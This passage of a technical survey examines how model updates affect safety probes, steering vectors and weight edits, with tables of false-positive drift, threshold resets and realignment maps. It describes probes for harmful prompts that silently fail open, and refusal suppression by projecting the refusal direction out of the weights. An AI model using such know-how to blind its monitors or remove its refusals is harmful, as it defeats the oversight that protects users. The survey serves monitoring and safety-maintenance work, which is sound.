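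For each cell, they trained a probe to detect harmful prompts on the old model and chose the layer where it worked best. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. A probe *fails closed* if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and *fails open* if the rate falls to half or less.

The table shows seven of the 18 cells. The second column is the average ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one.

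| Update | False positives, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
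| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, both instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells. None of these probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

All ten probes that failed closed also detected more harmful prompts than before, so their main problem was false alarms. The one probe that failed open is more worrying because its detection rate halved, and a developer watching the alarm count would have seen only that there were fewer alarms.

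Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases. In the first, eight of nine cells failed closed. In the second, two failed closed, one failed open and six stayed within the limits. They caution against comparing the phases to conclude that updates to instruct models are safer than the step from a base model. Every update in the first phase started from a base model, and both the old and new models read raw text. The second phase mostly used instruct models, which read each prompt in their own chat format, and it also differed in its data and in which tokens the probes averaged over. Any of these differences could explain the results.

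A short fine-tune can also severely damage stored probes. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral 7B on one general dataset and two safety datasets. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general dataset and 21 times its target with the safety dataset that did not overlap their test prompts. Training for 100 or 400 steps did less damage than 25, but each adapter was trained only once.

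Tsatsos also saw more false alarms. At the default threshold, probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### Why the threshold fails when the ranking survives

Suppose an update changes every score s to

s′ = a + bs

where b is positive. The order of the prompts stays the same, so AUROC is identical. But the probe now flags a prompt when a + bs ≥ T, which is the same as s ≥ (T − a)/b. The frozen threshold T behaves as if someone had replaced it with (T − a)/b on the old model. If this value is lower than T, the probe catches more harmful prompts and also raises more false alarms, as in the ten cells that failed closed.

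Shire and Kim estimate a and b from the scores of harmless prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of these scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same figures afterwards. Then

b = σ₁/σ₀ and a = μ₁ − bμ₀

They call this the two-moment model. If harmless scores are normally distributed, the new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts before the update have mean μ₀ = 0 and standard deviation σ₀ = 1, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is T = 2.33. Harmful prompts' scores have the same standard deviation and a mean of 2.07, so the probe detects 40% of them and has an AUROC of 0.93. An update then raises the harmless mean to μ₁ = 1 and the standard deviation to σ₁ = 1.3. With the same threshold, the false-positive rate rises to 1 − Φ(1.33/1.3), or about 15%. If the harmful scores change in the same way, the probe detects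 85% of harmful prompts and the AUROC is still 0.93. These invented numbers are close to the Mistral result in the first row of the table.

Before scoring the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded how well they expected this model to fit. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Using only the change in the mean lowered this to 73.0%. In the 22 combinations where the rate had moved substantially, the full model was within that range 77.3% of the time and the mean alone 40.9%, so the spread matters a good deal. The method needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change after an update but can't forecast it.

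As with steering, the same shift does relatively more damage at a strict threshold. In the Mistral example, the false-positive rate rose 17-fold with a 1% target and 5-fold with a 5% target. If 50 independent probes each have a false-positive rate of 0.02%, about 1% of harmless prompts trigger at least one alarm. The invented update above would raise each probe's rate to 2.5% and the share of harmless prompts with at least one alarm to 72%. No one has measured this for a real library. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed far into the tail and that the update shifts every probe in the same direction.

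### Why the studies disagree about ranking

In Duan's experiments, fine-tuning often damaged the ranking itself. Shire and Kim found almost no change in the ranking, and Tsatsos found little change even after distillation, which is a much heavier update than a LoRA adapter.

The task may be part of the reason, since Tsatsos used XSTest, which also supplied the prompts for Duan's most stable probe. But it cannot be the whole reason. Bakker and Louizos (2026) also tested ordinary probes on XSTest after LoRA fine-tuning, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a paper mainly about probes designed to move between models. Shire and Kim reported a loss there of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC, averaged over layers.

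A more likely explanation is where the probes read. Shire and Kim chose a good layer for each probe before the update, as did Tsatsos, while Duan pooled six fixed layers. Shire and Kim also found that AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at layers other than the chosen one. Duan's probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, while the others averaged over several tokens. When Shire and Kim read only the last position, AUROC for one update fell by 0.048, just short of a large drop. That test also changed the layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading only the last position.

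Shire and Kim consider the difference between the studies unexplained. If layer and token position explain it, a developer could make probes more durable by choosing both carefully at the start, but this would need a direct test.

### Realigning activations or resetting the threshold

The two studies also measure repairs differently. Duan judges a repair by whether it restores AUROC. Shire and Kim fitted realignment maps on stored prompts, kept the old probe and threshold, and checked the false-positive rate as well.

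With realignment, AUROC stayed within Duan's limits in every case, as it had without it, but the false-positive rate often remained wrong. With a general linear map, the rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in six of nine first-phase cells, four of nine second-phase cells and three of nine fine-tunes. Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so the two studies may have used different ones.

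A map can bring activations close to their old values on average and still leave a small error in the probe's scores. With a strict threshold, that small error can greatly change the false-positive rate. For example, if the realigned scores for harmless inputs have the right average but 15% too little spread, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes 0.3%.

Resetting the threshold is simpler:

1. Run stored harmless prompts through the updated model.
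2. Score them with the old probe.
3. Set the threshold so that the probe flags the intended share of them.

With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells. It requires no new labels, but the developer has to keep the prompts themselves because their old scores don't apply to a new model.

The reset doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts originally and 35.1% after the reset. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other first-phase cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

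If a probe's AUROC has fallen after an update, the developer has to realign the activations or retrain the probe, because changing the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks examples. The developer can then reset the threshold using the new scores. If AUROC hasn't fallen, resetting the threshold may be enough. In either case, both the stored prompts and the update must come from sources the developer trusts.

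The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic on which the developer wants to control false alarms. Live traffic is an unreliable substitute because it contains an unknown share of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tried keeping the total share of flagged traffic constant across the update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts took up most of the highest scores and pushed the threshold up, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them.

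AUROC is also a poor way to tell whether a reset is needed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first phase, Duan's criteria caught only 1.9% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim applied the normal formula to the mean and spread of stored harmless scores, which caught 91.8% of these cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold worked about as well, catching 93.6% and correctly clearing 88.6%.

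A large library needs strict thresholds, and setting them by counting takes far more stored prompts. If only 0.02% of harmless prompts should score above a threshold, a sample of 1,000 would usually include none that do. The normal formula needs fewer prompts, but that far from the average, its accuracy depends heavily on the scores being normally distributed. With either method, one run of the stored prompts through the updated model produces the activations for all the probes.

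Neither study establishes how quantization affects thresholds. Duan's results show that quantization rarely harms the ranking, and Shire and Kim did not test it. They mention another group's finding that pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights, lowered the share of prompts a probe flagged at a fixed threshold. A developer who quantizes a model should therefore check false-positive rates.

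### Successive stages of post-training

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by first fine-tuning it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then training it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and often finishing with reinforcement learning. Most of the change that matters to probes seems to happen during supervised fine-tuning.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes trained at each stage of the Olmo models. After supervised fine-tuning, the directions at all later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, or angles under 4°. The base model's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 with the later ones at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or about 44° and 34°.

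False-positive rates followed the same pattern in OLMo 2, where Shire and Kim tested each training stage. The rate rose to 5.9 times its old value after supervised fine-tuning, but to only 1.05 and 1.06 times after the next two stages. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the input from raw text to a chat format, which may have contributed. When they read only the last position of the prompt, supervised fine-tuning no longer counted as a failure.

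They also summarise two anonymous studies from October 2026. One followed frozen probes through the training stages of two models and found that most of the loss in probe performance came after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment recovered much of that loss but sometimes made a probe worse. The other study found that rankings held up but a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted, and that it drifted less when the starting model had already been post-trained.

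Reinforcement learning alone may hardly affect a probe. Tsatsos left models trained only this way out of the main comparison because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, which was too little change to test anything.

Post-training also tends to make properties easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that newly trained truthfulness probes made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo-3 models than on their bases, regardless of the number of training labels. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the new model scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probe had on the base model. An old probe that still works after an update may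 therefore be less accurate than a newly trained one.

A library built on a supervised checkpoint should therefore need less repair in the later stages than one built on the base model. This does not hold for every new release of an instruct model. The probe carried between Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and v0.2 failed open, although both models had been through post-training.

### Differences between servers

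Activations can vary even when the weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers slightly affects the total. That order can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. The number format also matters, since a 16-bit number keeps fewer digits than a 32-bit one.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compares the verdicts of 768 probes, trained on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, across three batch sizes and three number formats. When probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed between two runs. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varying, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

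Probes that read the answer were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, mainly because the generated text differed. A rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that token may then change. In one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size gave the two runs different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. The share of verdicts that changed was 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched and 12.9% where they didn't.

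Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token because about as many verdicts changed from negative to positive as the reverse. The probes detected spam and film-review sentiment, which is easier than detecting misuse. Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive.

Switching to another 16-bit format made most of Gemma-3-4B's stored activations invalid because the values were too large for that format to represent, so no probe could use them. A developer should check for invalid values before scoring anything.

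These differences also make it harder to compare a probe before and after an update. If each version of the model writes its own answers, rounding may change the probe's verdict even if the update did not affect the probe. To avoid this, a developer can keep the server settings fixed and run both versions on the same stored text.

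## What a model update does to steering vectors and edits

A developer can find a damaged probe by running it on labelled examples, but damage to a steering vector or an edit shows up only in the text the model writes. The vector may still load, or the edit may still be in the weights, without producing the intended behaviour. The effect of an update depends partly on whether the serving software adds the vector to the updated model or the developer wrote the change into the weights before the update.

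### How far a stored vector can miss

If an update rotates the activations, a stored probe separates examples less well, and a stored steering vector loses some of its intended effect and also pushes the model in an unintended direction. Suppose the direction for a behaviour turns by an angle θ. A vector of strength α then pushes by α·cos θ along the new direction and by α·sin θ at right angles to it. At 30°, the intended push is 87% of α and the sideways push is 50%. At 45°, both are 71%. Raising α restores the intended push but also increases the sideways one, which may be harmless or may cause side effects that the vector didn't have before.

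How far a direction moves depends on the behaviour and the training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models and worked for steering in both. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version had limited effect on the post-trained model. This may be because models learn most of their refusal behaviour in post-training.

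*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted during instruction fine-tuning in all three models tested. The largest shift came early, for example within the first pass through the data, so a short update can move the direction a long way.

The training method also affects how a direction changes. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests using three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include safety reasoning, and training on preferences for good answers over bad ones. In every case the refusal direction moved away from the base model's, and it ended up different for each method. Training on safety reasoning gave the most distinct direction in all three models.

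These angles are only a warning, because the cosine between old and new directions does not show whether either one controls refusal (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, 2026). To test whether a direction controls refusal, a developer has to apply or remove it and count refusals.

### Reusing reasoning vectors on related models

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer so that the model would answer maths questions correctly. They then tested the stored vectors by moving them between the base, instruct and maths versions of the same model.

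In the table, a normalized gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the model worse.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
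| Instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors moved from a base model to its instruct version, the transfer most like an ordinary update, kept 55% to 94% of the gain. Vectors moved the other way kept only 28% to 38%. The average across all 14 transfers was 37%, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning largely preserves these directions seems too strong outside the base-to-instruct case.

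The failures would have been hard to predict. Vectors from the maths model harmed the instruct model at 7 billion parameters but helped at 1.5 billion. Part of the reason may be that some vectors have quite specific effects. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about 75% of the vector's gain. A model that opens its answers differently might gain little from such a vector.

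### Reusing difference-of-means vectors

Later work tested vectors made more simply, by subtracting one average of activations from another. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a vector for reflection, the habit of stopping to recheck or change approach. They compared activations at the start of reflective paragraphs with those at the start of ordinary reasoning steps. They kept only the places where the model reliably reflected when they reran it. Subtracting the vector makes the model reflect less.

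The steering vector was made on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used unchanged on two other models. Other developers had made both models by training the original further with reinforcement learning, so the test resembles a real update.

| Model | Maths accuracy, unsteered | Maths accuracy, steered | Fall in reflective words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60.8% | 78.4% | 73% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% | 48% |
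| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% | 59% |

The vector still worked on both updated models, though it suppressed reflection less than on the source model. The accuracy gains are partly due to the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since a model that rechecks less is more likely to finish within the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered source model scored only 18.2%. Zhuang and colleagues did not build new vectors on the updated models, so it's unclear how much better a new one would have worked.

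Vectors for character traits, or *persona vectors*, also seem durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from base-model checkpoints, including early ones, still steered the fully post-trained model. Most of the suppression of traits happened during training on pairs of better and worse answers. A vector can therefore keep its direction while the model's normal level of the trait changes, so the developer may need to adjust the steering strength.

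An old vector can be more useful than a new one. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method sometimes failed to extract a vector for a trait the model resisted, but a vector from a related fine-tuned variant worked. This is a reason to keep old vectors even after rebuilding the library. The paper leaves open how well its wider findings about traits hold after fine-tuning.

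None of these studies moved a whole library. The results suggest that many vectors would keep some effect after ordinary post-training, but a few could become useless or harmful.

### Steering written into the weights before fine-tuning

With steering folded into the weights, the update can change the edited matrices themselves. Glass and colleagues tested this on five instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They suppressed refusal by projecting its direction out of the weights, fully in the Llama models and partly in the other two. They then trained all the weights in one of two ways:

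- *Supervised fine-tuning* used 262,144 example answers from a general dataset called OpenOrca. About 0.1% of them, or roughly 260, were refusals.
- *Reinforcement learning* used prompts from a dataset of human conversations, and a separate reward model scored the answers. This model gave low scores to harmful answers.

The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. The fifth column is a control, in which Glass and colleagues gave the original model the same supervised fine-tuning without steering it first.

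| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then supervised | Supervised only | Steered, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 | 10 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 94 | 7 |

They measured how much of the effect remained as

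preservation = (original − fine-tuned)/(original − steered)

On average, steering kept 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after reinforcement learning.

Some of the steering effect probably remained in SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, although its preservation of −0.04 looks like a complete reversal. The same training without steering (the control) raised SOLAR's refusal rate to 79%, and the steered version refused 17 points less. On average, steering lowered refusal by 84 points before fine-tuning and by 33 points afterwards, compared with the control.

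### How the behaviour returned while the edit stayed

Fine-tuning barely undid the edit. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the refusal or brevity direction, and found that fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the edit had changed on average, and no more than 2% in any run. When they compared the fine-tuning update with the whole edit, it had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. Across 20 runs, how much of the edit was reversed did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned.

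A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses when the score r is high, where

r = 1·a + 0·b

An edit that sets the activation along the refusal direction to 0 can make a model comply with harmful requests. Training on refusals can then make the model refuse again by giving weight to another feature that also rises for harmful requests but previously had no effect on refusal. The edit is still intact after this training, because the activation along the refusal direction is still 0.

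Training changed the weights along the steering direction nearly three times as much as along a random one. But in the runs with full projection, the new pattern of weights was almost perpendicular to the one the edit had removed, with a mean cosine of 0.071. Glass and colleagues did not trace which other parts of the model took over, and they measured only the matrices that held most of the edit.

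Projecting out the same direction a second time would probably achieve little, because after a full projection and supervised fine-tuning, the matrices contain only what training added along that direction, about 2% of the original amount. Glass and colleagues also expect that repeating the old steering would fail, though they did not test it. A developer would have to look for a new direction in the fine-tuned model. Glass and colleagues therefore prefer steering at run time where the serving software allows it.

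### Why the two training methods are not comparable

The gap between 69% and 2% does not show that reinforcement learning is safer for steering, because the two runs used different data, and supervised fine-tuning took more than twice as many steps at ten times the learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning also gave the model example refusals to imitate. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that refuses only 6% of harmful requests will rarely write a refusal that training can reward. Glass and colleagues therefore report the two results separately.

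They also wrote a brevity vector into the same models by amplifying its direction. The table gives the average answer length in tokens when the prompt asked for a brief summary.

| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then supervised | Steered, then reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
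| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

Steering for brevity still worked in every model after reinforcement learning. Part of the apparent effect came from the training, which also shortened the unsteered models' answers. Relative to those models, steering cut the average length by 38%, compared with 44% before training.

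After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it. Glass and colleagues argue that steering degrades more when the training data contradict it, since OpenOrca has refusals but few examples that directly contradict brevity. The averages fit this explanation, but SOLAR's result shows that an edit can fail even when the data don't obviously contradict it. A model may learn the usual answer length in its training data. A proper test of the explanation would vary the share of refusals in the data and keep everything else fixed.

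### Factual edits after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove facts that a developer has edited into a model. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, dataset, number of edits and training method. They edited each model, then fine-tuned it, mostly on commonsense questions. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

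The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits from ZsRE, the set of factual questions.

| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 85.31% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 81.70% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 45.18% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 55.11% | 24.74% |
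| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 46.00% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 51.53% | 24.36% |

The paper calls AlphaEdit's drop from 93.23% to 50.45% on Llama 2 the largest, but full fine-tuning of the same model caused a larger one. Some entries also look like copying errors. For example, MEMIT's four results for 1,000 edits to Llama 2 are identical on ZsRE and CounterFact. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

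Edits sometimes survived almost completely. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J, and MEMIT's success rate on GPT2-XL even rose. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gains to edits that had been blocking each other. One edit may make "English" a less likely answer while another is meant to produce that answer, so the second can start working once fine-tuning erases the first.

### Why edits in a null space may be exposed

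Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit's edits lie along directions that ordinary text hardly activates, so fine-tuning on ordinary text can overwrite them with little effect on the training loss.

In plain gradient descent, the change to a matrix is a sum of terms ekᵀ, where k is a key from the training text and e is an error signal. If every training key is orthogonal to a direction n, then k·n = 0 and the matrix's response to n doesn't change. Full fine-tuning should therefore preserve the matrix's response to a true null space, although optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient can still change it. In LoRA, however, one of the two small matrices starts with random values, so the update BA can change the response to any direction, including the null-space directions that hold AlphaEdit's edits.

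The results only partly fit this account. AlphaEdit's edits survived full fine-tuning better than they survived LoRA in GPT-J, but not in Llama 2. When Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-J with LoRA, MEMIT lost as much as AlphaEdit. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit lost far more than MEMIT, but it started with many more working edits and still had slightly more afterwards.

### Edits that fail in unchanged weights

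Fine-tuning can make an edit fail by changing other parts of the model, even when the edited weights stay the same. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by freezing the layers that AlphaEdit had changed and fine-tuning only the others. Success on 1,000 CounterFact edits fell from 100% to 60.3%, and checking the edited weights would not have revealed the failures.

An edit links a key to a value. Earlier layers produce the key, so training them can change the key for a given question. Later layers turn the value into an answer, and training can change how they do this.

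Freezing layers may still help preserve edits during fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited single facts into an early layer of GPT-2 XL. When they fine-tuned only the last 8 of its 48 layers, the model kept edited facts as well as facts from its original training. Training these late layers cannot change the edit's key. However, freezing also limits what the model can learn, and if edits occupy every layer, none are left to train.

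Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that training only some layers erases more edits than training all of them. But their success rate for training all of Llama 2's layers, 90.55%, is identical to their main result for GPT2-XL with DoRA. Their main results for Llama 2 are between 48.6% and 56.9%. Compared with those results, freezing the edited layers preserved slightly more edits, so the findings would no longer conflict.

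### Counting the edits that flip

An average success rate can hide changes in individual edits. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work before an update. If the update breaks ten and revives eight that had failed, success falls by only two points, although ten facts are now wrong that used to be right. To capture this, Cheng and colleagues define the *edit flip ratio*:

edit flip ratio = edits that worked before but fail after / edits that worked before

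In this example it is 10/90, or 11%. The highest value they report is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA.

The flip ratio is useful for any library, but the published values should be read with care. For 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, success on CounterFact was 100% both before and after DoRA fine-tuning, yet the reported flip ratio was 2%. These figures contradict each other if they use the same test of success. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the result for each item before and after an update and calculating the ratio from those records.

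### What the model answers after losing an edit

When a model update erases an edit, the old answer does not usually return. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to answer that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then fine-tuned it on web text with related passages removed. After 1.2 passes through the data, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to 4.9%. "Intel" became the most likely answer, at 17%, and the correct answer, "Microsoft", did not return to the top three.

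This edit would still pass the usual CounterFact test, because "Apple" remained more likely than "Microsoft". This may be one reason edits often seem to survive better on CounterFact than on ZsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer itself. A developer who checks only that the old answer has not returned would also miss the failure.

Facts from the model's original training were much more stable under fine-tuning than edited facts. Editing reduced the share of original facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, and the share stayed there after fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang suggest that the model learned these facts from many different phrasings and stores them across many layers, whereas an edit often relies on one phrasing and a few layers. The edits were less stable even though the model was more confident in them before fine-tuning, when it gave edited answers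 a probability above 99% and original facts about 60%.

When an edit fails after fine-tuning, adding its stored update ΔW again is risky because the first copy may still be in the weights. In that case, W + 2ΔW changes the value for the edited key by twice the intended amount. The developer has to compute a new edit on the fine-tuned model, or fine-tune the unedited model first and then make the edits.

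## Rebuilding or carrying over a library on a new model

A developer can rebuild an item from its stored data (re-derivation), which requires nothing from the old model. Another option is to translate the old item into the new model's activation space (realignment). This requires no examples of the behaviour, but the developer needs both models' activations on the same texts.

### Rebuilding from stored data

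Re-derivation can run almost automatically. The pipeline for persona vectors, the character-trait vectors that held up well after post-training, has roughly six steps:

1. A developer writes a short description of the trait.
2. A language model turns the description into opposing instructions, a set of questions and a scoring guide.
3. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
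4. A judge model scores the answers, and the software discards those that don't match their instruction.
5. The software averages the activations over each group of answers and subtracts one average from the other, which gives one vector per layer.
6. The developer tries the vectors at several layers and strengths and keeps the best setting.

The first two steps produce text that the developer can store, so an update requires repeating only the other four. If the new model resists the trait, too few answers may pass the filter in step 4.

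A version that needs less compute records activations on fixed text, so this step requires no generation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) took two-choice questions, appended either the answer that matched the behaviour or the one that didn't, and recorded the activation at that answer. Braun also compared seven prompt formats, with and without instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Changing the format during a rebuild, like changing the method, may therefore alter a vector's side effects.

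You can rebuild a probe and a steering vector from the same examples, but the two should not share a direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the best probe direction for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both disturbed unrelated text equally. The difference of means was also a worse probe.

### How many examples a vector needs

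Braun tested how quickly a steering vector stabilises as examples are added, for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations, then built vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and measured their cosine similarity with the reference. For most behaviours, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

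The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which slightly inflates their agreement with it. If the pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.95 in this test corresponds to about 0.93 with the vector that unlimited data would give. That is still close, so 150 pairs seems a reasonable default for similar behaviours, but the test covered only one layer of one older model.

A vector can be stable and still be useless for steering. Steering worked best where the individual differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions. For the six least steerable behaviours, the differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the final vector. More data would only make their average more precise. A developer can check how closely the differences align on the new model before generating any steered text.

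### What a rebuild costs

Most of the work is in the last step. Suppose a library has 200 steering vectors, and the developer tries each at 3 layers and 5 strengths on 50 prompts:

200 × 3 × 5 × 50 = 150,000 generations

This excludes any tests of combinations. Collecting 150 pairs of answers per vector from the new model would add at least 60,000 generations. At the speed of Ong and colleagues' side-effect measurements, 210,000 answers would take about 330 GPU-hours, although scoring one trait per answer instead of 67 should take less compute.

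Choosing the layer in advance would cut the search to 50,000 generations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) chooses the layer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from an earlier layer. The method counts how often the correct next word ranks first at each layer, and it requires no training. For four of five groups of concepts, steering at the layer with the highest count worked as well, or nearly as well, as steering at the best layer.

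Developers can also use the same measure to choose which concepts to try. Across 24 carefully matched pairs of concepts, its rank correlation with the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama almost as well (0.85), so a developer could screen concepts on a smaller model.

The method is less promising for a mixed library. When Billa compared concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer significant. The tests also used single-token answers, and it's unclear what the correct next word would be for a behaviour such as brevity.

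### Mapping one activation space onto another

The texts for realignment need not have anything to do with the behaviours. Let the columns of X be the old model's activations, for example at the last token of each text, and the columns of Y the new model's, with the averages subtracted. A least-squares map M minimises

‖MX − Y‖² + λ‖M‖²

and the solution is

M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The penalty λ keeps the entries of M small, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. This version is called *ridge regression*.

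A rotation map allows no stretching. The developer computes the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ and uses

R = UVᵀ

This is the *orthogonal Procrustes* solution. It drops Σ, so R preserves lengths and angles (it may include a reflection). If the models have different dimensions, R preserves them only within a subspace the two share.

Steering vectors and probes need different formulas when the map stretches some directions. Suppose the new activation is h′ = Mh + b. Adding v to h changes h′ by Mv, because b cancels, so the new steering vector is Mv. A probe has to turn new activations into old scores, which requires a map in the other direction, h = Nh′ + c. Its score is then

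w·(Nh′ + c) = (Nᵀw)·h′ + w·c

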